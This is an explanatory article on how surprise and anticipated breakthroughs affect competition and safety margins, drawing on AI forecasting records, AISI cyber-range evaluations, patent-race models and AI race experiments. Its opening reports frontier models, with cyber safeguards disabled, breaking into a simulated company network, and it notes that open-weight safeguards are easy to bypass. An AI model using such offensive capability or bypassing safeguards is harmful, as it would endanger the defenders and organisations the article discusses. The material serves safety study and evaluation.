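# Surprise and anticipated breakthroughs: their effects on competition and safety margins in AI and other technologies

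## What counts as a surprise breakthrough, and what is a safety margin?

In a technology race, several companies or governments each try to be the first to build the same thing. A breakthrough is a large advance by one competitor. Whether the others expected it or were surprised could affect how hard they compete afterwards and how much time is left to make the technology safe. Historians have asked about this effect in nuclear weapons and spaceflight, and economists have asked about it in patents. It has become a practical question in artificial intelligence (AI), because a handful of companies release stronger models every few months and have to fit safety testing between releases.

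On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from its hardest hacking test yet. The test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it. Two models from the American company OpenAI solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got in on all 11 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*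 (2026), the range has no deliberately planted weak point. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do.

That remark covers only AISI's view of the event's date. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier and had itself already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, so its staff were presumably less surprised.

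A **surprise breakthrough** is an advance that a given observer had thought unlikely at that date, from that source or at that size. An **anticipated breakthrough** is one that the observer expected at roughly that time and had the chance to prepare for. Some cases fall between the two, such as when a government sees an advance coming but can do nothing about it.

### Four things that can surprise

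An advance can be unexpected because people thought it impossible, because of who achieved it, because of when it came, or because the step was so large. The same advance can be surprising in some of these ways and not in others. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. By then it was not very surprising that a machine could do this, because systems from Google DeepMind had taken silver the year before by solving four of the six problems (The Decoder, 2025). The source was less expected, since DeepMind was the company with the track record in this contest, and for many people the date was less expected too. The score rose only from four problems to five, but the change in method seemed larger, since DeepMind's 2024 systems had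 combined a language model with elements of classic search algorithms, while OpenAI said it had used a standard language model.

The distinction matters because rivals can use each kind of news differently. News that a goal is feasible helps any company that doubted it could be reached, even one that is far behind, because the company no longer risks spending years on a dead end. A breakthrough from an unexpected source changes which competitors a company needs to watch. If a breakthrough comes earlier than expected, a company has reason to distrust its other forecasts too. A follower can judge from the size of the advance how much ground it has to make up.

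A breakthrough can also surprise people without putting anyone ahead. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Google's team said in a statement, reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that its own model had received the first official gold-level grade from the Olympiad's coordinators. Google had taken part officially and was waiting for permission to publish. OpenAI's result may have surprised the public, but it gave OpenAI almost no lead over Google.

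### Surprise depends on the observer

The people closest to a project usually learn of an advance first. In a post that Willison also quoted, Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the Olympiad model, wrote that at a leading lab "you usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". Frontier capabilities are those of the most capable models in existence. The deployment lag is the time between an internal advance and the moment when outsiders can observe it. Brown's post was about an exception, a result so new that it surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. This can happen when the team responsible is small and has only just succeeded.

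Engineers at rival companies lack this inside view, but they know what they have tried themselves and can often guess what a competitor is trying. Investors see products, revenue and spending plans. Governments may have access to unreleased models, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, but can still find their plans out of date. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI would pose a greater risk than expected. Their statement said that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (covered in Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). The general public mostly learns of an advance from a headline, at release or later.

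Even among professional and amateur forecasters, the same events have looked fast to some and slow to others. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely rapid. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded it in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Progress in 2025 was therefore somewhat slower than expected for readers who had taken the scenario as their forecast, but faster than expected for most other people who wrote down a forecast.

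### The parts of a safety margin

The **safety margin** is the time and effort available for testing and safeguards before anyone uses a system or matches it, minus the time and effort they require. It can be negative. It depends on three periods of time that are easily confused.

The **lead** is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can already do. AISI has measured the lead of the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, over the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from the American company Anthropic dated February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore reported a lead of four months on the short tasks and seven on the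 longer attacks, down from six to ten months in its earlier measurements. How far ahead a company is depends on the task.

The **testing window** is the time a developer actually takes between finishing a model and releasing it. It differs from the lead, which limits how long the developer can test before a rival catches up. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, days before the launch, though OpenAI could test for longer.

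A safety margin can also be the time that outsiders have to prepare. Hospitals, banks and software companies, for example, must repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. This time starts when outsiders learn what is coming and ends when the dangerous ability reaches people who would misuse it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders with less time. Developers can enforce safeguards on closed models, but safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

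In a hypothetical example, a developer finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March. A rival will match it on 1 July, and an open-weight model with the same abilities will appear on 1 October. Proper testing takes three months, and outside defenders need nine months to repair their systems.

- The lead is six months, but the testing window is only two. Testing falls one month short, although the developer could have taken four more months without losing first place.
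- If defenders first hear of the model's abilities at release, they have seven months and fall two months short.
- If they had anticipated it and started work the previous October, they would have had twelve months, three more than they needed.

In this example, surprise takes five months from the defenders and doesn't affect the developer. It could even help the developer, because a rival caught off guard may start later, which would give the developer a longer lead and more time for testing. The developer may or may not use that extra time for safety.

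### Measuring surprise by recorded forecasts

The most direct way to find out whether an advance surprised people is to look up what they predicted. In information theory, the surprise of an event to which an observer gave probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so an event given a 50% chance carries 1 bit of surprise and one given a 7% chance carries 3.8. Most forecasters give a single number or a range instead of a probability, so their surprise has to be measured by how far the forecast missed.

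Benjamin Todd, who writes on AI and has forecast it himself, compared 18 months of AI progress with various groups' predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were on the whole slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to expect what these leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

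The largest misses came in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Those are seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though as of October the result still awaited formal validation, which could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, which gives the 3.8 bits above. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

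The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. Language models had also done much better on several academic tests than these participants expected, and superforecasters were again the furthest off.

However, forecasters do not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined the predictions of 421 people from a survey by the newsletter AI Digest. Their median forecast was close on most benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), too low on hacking tasks and revenue, and too high on one test of programming. The table shows some of their forecasts beside those Todd collected.

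| Quantity and target date | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Epoch AI |
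| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 | Todd |

FrontierMath appears twice and is the most instructive case. The survey's respondents predicted the score for the end of 2025 almost exactly. Todd, who made a forecast after joining an expert panel in August 2025, expected the score to be lower than that even a full year later, and was still more bullish than most of the panel. So the same progress was an anticipated advance for one group and a surprise for another. The survey's respondents were unusual, though. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

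Recorded forecasts have other weaknesses, such as outdated starting figures. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a revenue figure that was some months old, and Epoch AI estimated that a current one might have raised the median forecast to about $19 billion. That would account for about $3 billion of a miss of more than $14 billion. The wording of a question can also mislead. Todd made his formal forecasts as part of LEAP, a panel set up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. According to the discussion beneath the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, one question asked for a prediction about other people's judgements, but the first report did not present the answers that way and the institute had to correct it. Todd blames a different mistake for some of his own misses. He had not fully understood that early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% is as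 big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The most serious gap for the study of races is that competitors rarely publish what they expect of one another. Surveys cover onlookers' beliefs, but we usually don't know what a rival laboratory's managers thought the week before a release.

### Measuring surprise by departure from a trend

Where nobody recorded a forecast, a researcher can fit a curve to past progress and see how far a new result lies above it. AISI does this for hacking. It gives each task in a set of self-contained exercises a length, meaning the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the answer was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date:

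H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H is the task length, H₀ its starting value, t the number of months since the start and d the doubling time. AISI estimated d at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9, so a task length of 16 minutes would grow to 45 or 94 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both curves. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

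The size of such a surprise depends heavily on the trend it is measured against. A model that handles tasks four times as long as the trend implies is two doublings ahead. It is 16 months early if the doubling time is 8 months, and a little over nine months early if it is 4.7. Few data points support either figure, although AISI found that the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and software-task data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar 4.2 months.

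AISI's test also has a ceiling on the task lengths it can measure. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could show that it was above the trend but not how far above. These results came with a cap on how much text each model could process per task. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length.

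The deeper problem is that a trend line doesn't record what anyone expected. AISI says its curve is "not a future prediction", yet The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported the same findings as progress "faster than anyone expected". AISI had not asked anyone what they expected. A competitor that knew of a promising new method might have predicted a result far above the curve, and an observer who had never seen the curve might have been surprised by a result on it.

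### Measuring surprise by market reaction

Share prices reflect what investors expect, so a sudden move after an announcement suggests that the announcement contained news. Economists usually subtract the part of the move that the wider market explains. If a company's shares tend to move 1.2 times as much as the market, and they fall 10% on a day when the market falls 2%, the market explains 2.4 percentage points of the fall. The remaining 7.6-point fall is the "abnormal" return.

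An advantage of this method is that investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong. But prices follow expected profits, so a startling technical advance that earns nobody anything may not move them. Several of the leading AI developers were private companies in 2025 and had no daily share price, so researchers have to look at chip makers and other suppliers instead. Other news on the same day can also move prices. Investors can be slow to react, too. Chip shares fell over the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, a week after it had released the model that caused the alarm. Such a price move shows when investors paid attention, and rival engineers may have noticed much earlier.

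### Visible inputs and hidden methods

Some advances are easier to foresee because outsiders can observe the resources they require. The largest AI models need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide because they take a year or more to build, need permits and a power supply, and can be photographed by satellite during construction. Outsiders can use the power supply to estimate how many chips a data centre will hold, and then roughly how much computation a company will have for training models. If an advance comes mainly from more computation, rivals can therefore foresee at least its approximate date well beforehand.

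A new training method gives much less visible warning. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team began the Olympiad project only a few months before the contest. Satellites would not have detected that work. An improvement can also arrive without a new product. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview under the same name, and it completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

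The contrast between computation and methods is one of degree. Computation makes an advance possible but doesn't determine what the resulting model will be good at, so a rival may know when a stronger model is coming and still misjudge what it can do. Rivals can also see signs of a new method in earlier products. Brown pointed out that OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 thought for seconds, a later product for minutes and the Olympiad model for hours. Anyone who had used the first two could have predicted that a later model would think for longer, even without knowing how OpenAI would achieve it. Google reached the same standard in the same summer, which suggests that the general direction was no secret.

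### Which surprises people remember

Comparisons of past breakthroughs have a selection problem. People remember episodes as surprises because the episodes caused alarm, and historians seldom write about surprises that rivals ignored. A collection of famous surprises will therefore make surprise look like a powerful cause of racing whether or not it is one.

The effect can be strong. Suppose that rivals sped up after 30% of surprise advances and 30% of anticipated ones, so surprise made no difference. If there were 20 surprises, rivals sped up after six of them. If historians write about all six but only two of the other 14, their readers will find that rivals sped up after six of eight surprises, or 75% instead of 30%.

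Whether people call an advance a surprise can also change afterwards. Once an advance has caused a crisis, officials and executives have a motive to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while people who predicted it have a motive to say that it was obvious. An advance that fails to arrive on time produces no episode. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's biggest problem by the end of 2025. The true figure was about 0.6%, so they were wrong by a factor of three, but there was no event for anyone to remember.

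The best protection is to combine evidence that predates the event, such as dated forecasts, intelligence estimates, budgets and internal memos, with a list of advances compiled without looking at how rivals reacted. Such early evidence is now fairly common for benchmark scores but rare for competitors' private expectations, which often come to light only decades later, when archives open.

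## Does a rival's breakthrough make a firm speed up or give up?

When a rival makes a breakthrough, a firm trying to build the same thing is less likely to win, because the rival is ahead. But the breakthrough is also evidence that the goal is within reach, and it may be easier than the firm had thought. Jansen (1999), in *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, called the discouragement from a rival's lead the "strategic effect" and the encouragement from its success the "informational effect". Which effect is stronger depends partly on what the firm believed beforehand, so it matters whether the breakthrough was a surprise.

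Economists have mostly studied these effects in models of patent races, in which the first firm to finish an invention takes most or all of the reward.

### Why a follower may give up

The discouragement effect is the drop in a firm's effort when it sees that it is far behind. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) modelled a simple version in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. Two firms must each complete a fixed number of steps to win a patent. In every period, a firm can stop, take one step, or take two at more than twice the cost. Each firm knows how many steps its rival had completed by the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing now.

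Suppose the patent is worth 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. If both firms are six steps from the finish, both take double steps, since a firm that went slower would fall behind. They finish together after three periods. Each has spent 9 for an even chance at the patent. That chance is worth 10, so each expects a profit of 1.

Now suppose one firm has a breakthrough and jumps two steps ahead. The other firm drops out, because the leader can always respond in time to stay in front. With no rival left, the leader switches to single steps, takes four periods to finish and earns 16. The patent therefore arrives one period later than it would have without the breakthrough. If the gap is only one step, neither firm's behaviour is predictable. The follower sometimes quits and sometimes sprints, and the leader sometimes hurries in case the follower sprints.

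In another version of this model, where discovery is partly luck, a follower with almost as good a chance of winning as the leader still drops out if it can never overtake the leader's accumulated knowledge and both firms would lose money if both stayed in. The possibility of leapfrogging, or jumping into the lead, keeps a follower in the race. This can happen if the research has several stages and the follower is lucky in an early one, or if firms see each other's progress late, which lets a firm that is slightly behind catch up before the leader reacts. Fudenberg and colleagues show that as this delay shrinks to zero, even a follower one step behind drops out. The chance to surprise the leader therefore helps keep such a race competitive.

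In other models, the follower eases off instead of quitting. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes a greater effort than the follower and that both efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that the leader also works harder than the follower in a two-stage race, and that both work harder if the follower draws level. A breakthrough by the leader therefore widens the gap and slows the race, while one by the follower closes the gap and makes competition fiercer.

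*An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) is one exception within this family of models. In its model, firms build up knowledge that keeps its value during the race, and under some conditions the firm that is behind tries to catch up.

### Why a follower may speed up

In the patent races described so far, the firms know how hard the goal is. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, Choi (1991) assumes instead that they don't know the hazard rate, which is the chance of success in the next short period, given no success so far. A rival's success at an intermediate stage is then evidence that the rate is high. Choi sums up the follower's reasoning as "If you can do that, why not me?" This feasibility news can outweigh the discouragement of being behind.

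A rival's breakthrough can make a firm speed up by showing that an innovation is feasible. Jansen gives the classic example of IBM's 1986 breakthrough in superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, which was followed by a research race. He expects this effect in fundamental innovations but not in marginal product improvements, where firms have little left to learn about feasibility. A leader's early success is also good news for its rivals, so the leader may prefer to keep it secret.

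A rival's breakthrough would immediately remove a firm's doubts about whether an innovation can work, whereas a long wait without one increases them. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, modelled firms that are unsure how easy an innovation is. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, found a similar effect when firms can hide their failures. A firm that sees nobody else investing may suspect that the others have privately found a flaw, so it waits longer and gathers more evidence of its own.

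A rival's success may also show other firms where to look. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) had groups of four people search a board for hidden treasures. The treasures lay in clusters of three, so one find raised the chance of the next from about 5% to at least 33%. In one condition only the finder could use this information, and in the other everybody could. Their theoretical analysis predicted that players would search less for the valuable first treasure if others could exploit it, but players put in more effort overall when everybody could use the finds. Because the experiment compared protected with unprotected discoveries, it bears more on how useful a rival's find is to followers than on whether it changes their minds about what is possible.

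### A worked example

To combine the two effects, suppose a firm's incentive to stay in the race equals the chance that the goal is feasible times the firm's chance of winning if it is. Two firms start level, so each has a 0.5 chance of winning if the goal is feasible. Then one builds a working prototype, which proves that the goal is feasible but doesn't end the race. The other firm's chance of winning falls to 0.2.

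| Follower's earlier belief that the goal was feasible | Incentive before | Incentive after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | Speeds up |
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | No change |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | Eases off |

The follower speeds up if its earlier belief that the technology would work was lower than its new chance of winning divided by its old one. In this example the threshold is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the same breakthrough makes a follower work harder if its belief was below 40% and ease off if it was above.

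After the breakthrough, though, all three followers have the same incentive. The doubter tries harder than it did before, but no harder than the believer. An observer will therefore see a surge from the doubter when measuring the change in effort, but no difference between the two firms when measuring the level.

Whether this brings more competitors or fewer depends on the cost of taking part. If the prize is worth $100 million and taking part costs $18 million, the doubter stays out while its expected gain is $15 million and joins when that rises to $20 million. The believer stays in throughout. If taking part costs $25 million, the doubter never joins and the believer leaves.

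Only surprise about feasibility has this encouraging effect. If a follower was already certain that the goal could be reached, its incentive falls from 0.50 to 0.20, even if it is surprised by who got there. An unexpectedly early breakthrough is a partial exception because it suggests that the work is easier than people thought. Choi's model is closer to this uncertainty about difficulty than to a yes-or-no question of feasibility.

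The example assumes, among other things, that the follower's chance of winning falls to 0.2. If the follower can still leapfrog the rival, or can copy much of what the rival did, its chance might fall only to 0.4. It would then speed up unless it had already been more than 80% sure that the goal was feasible, so discouragement would be rare.

The example also assumes that either firm can do what the other can. But a rival may have succeeded because of data, equipment or staff that the follower lacks. If, for that reason, the rival's prototype raises the doubter's belief only from 0.3 to 0.6, the doubter's incentive falls from 0.15 to 0.12 and it eases off, as the believer does.

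The example also gives the loser nothing, which Jansen calls an extreme setting. If the runner-up earns 40% of the prize, a feasible goal is worth 0.70 of the prize (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) to a firm that is level and 0.52 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) to one that is behind. The break-even belief rises from 0.4 to about 0.74, so a breakthrough that most firms half expected would still draw them into the race. This may be the most important of the three corrections, because few markets leave the second firm with nothing.

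A firm can expect to gain little from staying in a race and still have a strong reason to try harder. In the patent race with steps, two firms that are level expect very little profit but still put in as much effort as they can, because a small extra effort decides who wins.

### Pressure before a breakthrough

Competitors can also speed up before anyone has made a breakthrough, because they expect a rival to move. Preemption means acting early so that a rival cannot act first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses it for two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology.

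In a simplified example, two companies are each developing a product that improves with time. The value of releasing first rises steadily from 10 in month 3 to 40 in month 12, while releasing second is worth 10 at any date. Both companies would like to wait until month 12. But a company that expects its rival to release in month 12 does better to release in month 11, when coming first is still worth almost 37. The rival can work this out and aims for month 10. This reasoning continues back to month 3, when coming first is worth no more than coming second. The first product is therefore released with nine months less development than both companies wanted, even though neither was surprised.

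Preemption equalises rents in that the two firms earn the same, because they have competed away the advantage of being first. But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can wait and adopt late if a firm gains little enough by moving ahead of its rival. The pressure to adopt early therefore comes from the size of the first mover's advantage as well as from the expectation that somebody will move.

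A company often doesn't know whether it has a rival close behind. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models researchers who make breakthroughs in private and then decide how long to develop them before going public. For example, a software company could spend more time removing bugs, or a drug company could run more tests for side effects. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the product's value grows faster than the risk of losing the race reduces it. If another month of work adds 10% to the value and carries a 4% risk that a rival publishes first, the expected value rises by about 6%. If the risk is 15%, the expected value falls by about 6%.

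Researchers therefore spend less time on each idea when breakthroughs become more frequent, even if they see no sign of a particular rival. But secrecy makes competition weaker than in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, because a researcher who isn't sure that a rival exists has less reason to give up all the benefits of waiting.

Charles Darwin stopped delaying publication of his theory of evolution only after a possible rival became an actual one. In 1856 he learned of a paper by another naturalist, Alfred Russel Wallace, on the introduction of new species. He was torn between finishing a complete account of his theory and quickly publishing a short one, and the possibility of a rival made him uneasy for two years. In 1858 a parcel from Wallace showed him that he had a direct competitor, and he decided to publish a sketch. Their papers were read together on 1 July.

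### Two laboratory races

In these patent races, a firm that hurries can lose money but can't cause an accident. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of AI development, keeps the same competitive pressure and adds a risk of disaster that all firms share. Researchers can also study the problem in laboratory experiments by watching what people do when speed is dangerous and a rival is pulling ahead.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units of play money, convertible into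 cash, and tied players shared the prize.

Unsafe choices risked a setback that wiped out a winner's earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. But a player whose opponent always chose Safe could win the race with a single Unsafe choice, at a 10% risk, and expect about 99.

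Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, choosing Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. Their appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe about 64% of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.9 times as high (coefficient 0.640, p = 0.001), enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002) after accounting for the player's first-round choice. It was positive in every version of the analysis, but in the type of regression that the researchers had registered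 in advance, it fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less robust. In the analysis most favourable to it, the coefficient for each step ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), so being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. When the analysis left out the first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). Both figures apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. The estimates imply the reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, who were more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were. A simpler analysis that averages over these situations also gives a positive coefficient, 0.106.

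The rules of the game may explain part of any such effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment at no risk. A laggard might therefore choose Unsafe even if it didn't fear falling behind.

The risk in the game was also private, so a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an accident with a dangerous technology can hurt everyone. The researchers kept the competition the same in all three groups and caution that their regressions do not show cause and effect. They also did not vary surprise. Players saw each other's progress after every round and could gain at most half a step on a rival at a time, so nobody could make a sudden breakthrough.

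An experiment on patent races gives stronger evidence about effort. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people compete in 470 races based on the model with single and double steps. They added a bonus step for both players whenever both invested, to represent what firms learn from each other. The players started level in some races, and in others one player started two or four steps ahead.

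As the theory predicts, players who were level tried hardest, leaders came next and followers tried least. On a scale from 0 to 2, average effort in the longer races was 1.65 for players who were level, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But followers did not give up nearly as soon as the theory says they should:

| Steps behind | Followers making no effort | Followers making maximum effort |
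|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% |

In theory, every follower in this table should have stopped. In the experiment, most followers stopped only when they were four or more steps behind, and a two-step gap, which ends the race in theory, led to a burst of competition. Players came closer to the theory in the second half of the sessions, so some of the early persistence was probably due to inexperience. Earlier experiments had mixed results. Kassab and Xie report that Zizzo (2002) found no greater investment by leaders than by followers, while Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition raised investment by firms that were level with their rivals and lowered it for laggards.

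This experiment did not test surprise either, because players knew that the finish could be reached, how far away it was and where their opponent stood. It could therefore show whether a rival's lead discouraged players, but not how they would respond to news that the finish could be reached.

Laggards eased off in the patent race experiment but may have taken more risks in the AI race experiment. The results probably differ because the players had different choices. Effort cost money in the patent race, so a player with little hope of winning could save by stopping. In the AI race nobody could stop, and the dangerous option paid more. A real company that falls behind can both cut its research budget and skip tests to release its next product sooner, so a laggard that reduces its effort won't necessarily take more care.

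## Is a race safer when competitors know where they stand?

The patent-race models show how a rival's position changes a firm's effort. To show how it changes a firm's caution, a model must let firms trade safety for speed and have an accident hurt everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind, in which teams race to develop the first very powerful AI. The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. In a later model that leaves more to luck, the race is often safer when competitors know where they stand.

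### A race with a safety choice

Each of n teams has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are drawn independently at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7 and loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8.

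The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so in this example the chance of disaster is 60%. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability μ determines how much cutting corners can help a team win. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. One point seldom changes who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it outweighs any difference in capability if they range from 0 to 0.5.

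### Safety at three levels of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams choose when each does the best it can, given what the others do.

With no information, teams don't know even their own capability. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when (ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety (s = 1).

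With private information, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. Its safety is x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. A strong team gains little by hurrying because it will probably win anyway.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, measured in capability and not in months, and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the second team. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

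For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the no-information formula gives a safety level of 1, so the risk of disaster is 0. With private information, each team's safety level is half its capability, and averaging over all possible winners gives a risk of 1/3. With public information, the risk is 5/12. The table shows this case and three others, calculated from the same formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
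|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Having no information is always safest. Public information is safer than private information only in the last row, where enmity and μ are both low. At an enmity of 0.5, private information is safer once μ exceeds about 1.67.

A team with capability 1.6 illustrates why public information does harm in the first row. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of 0.8. If it learns that its rival is at 0.4, it can raise its safety to 1, but if it learns that its rival is at 1.5, it cuts its safety to 0.1. Learning the rival's capability can add at most 0.2 to the team's safety but can take away up to 0.8. Averaged over all the weaker rivals it might have, its safety falls to 0.69 when it knows their capability.

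The danger with private information is different: weak teams cut corners without knowing whether they need to. The risk is high only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. With public information, the risk can be high whenever the top two teams are close. As μ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, while the chance that the top two are close falls only in proportion to 1/μ, so private information eventually becomes safer.

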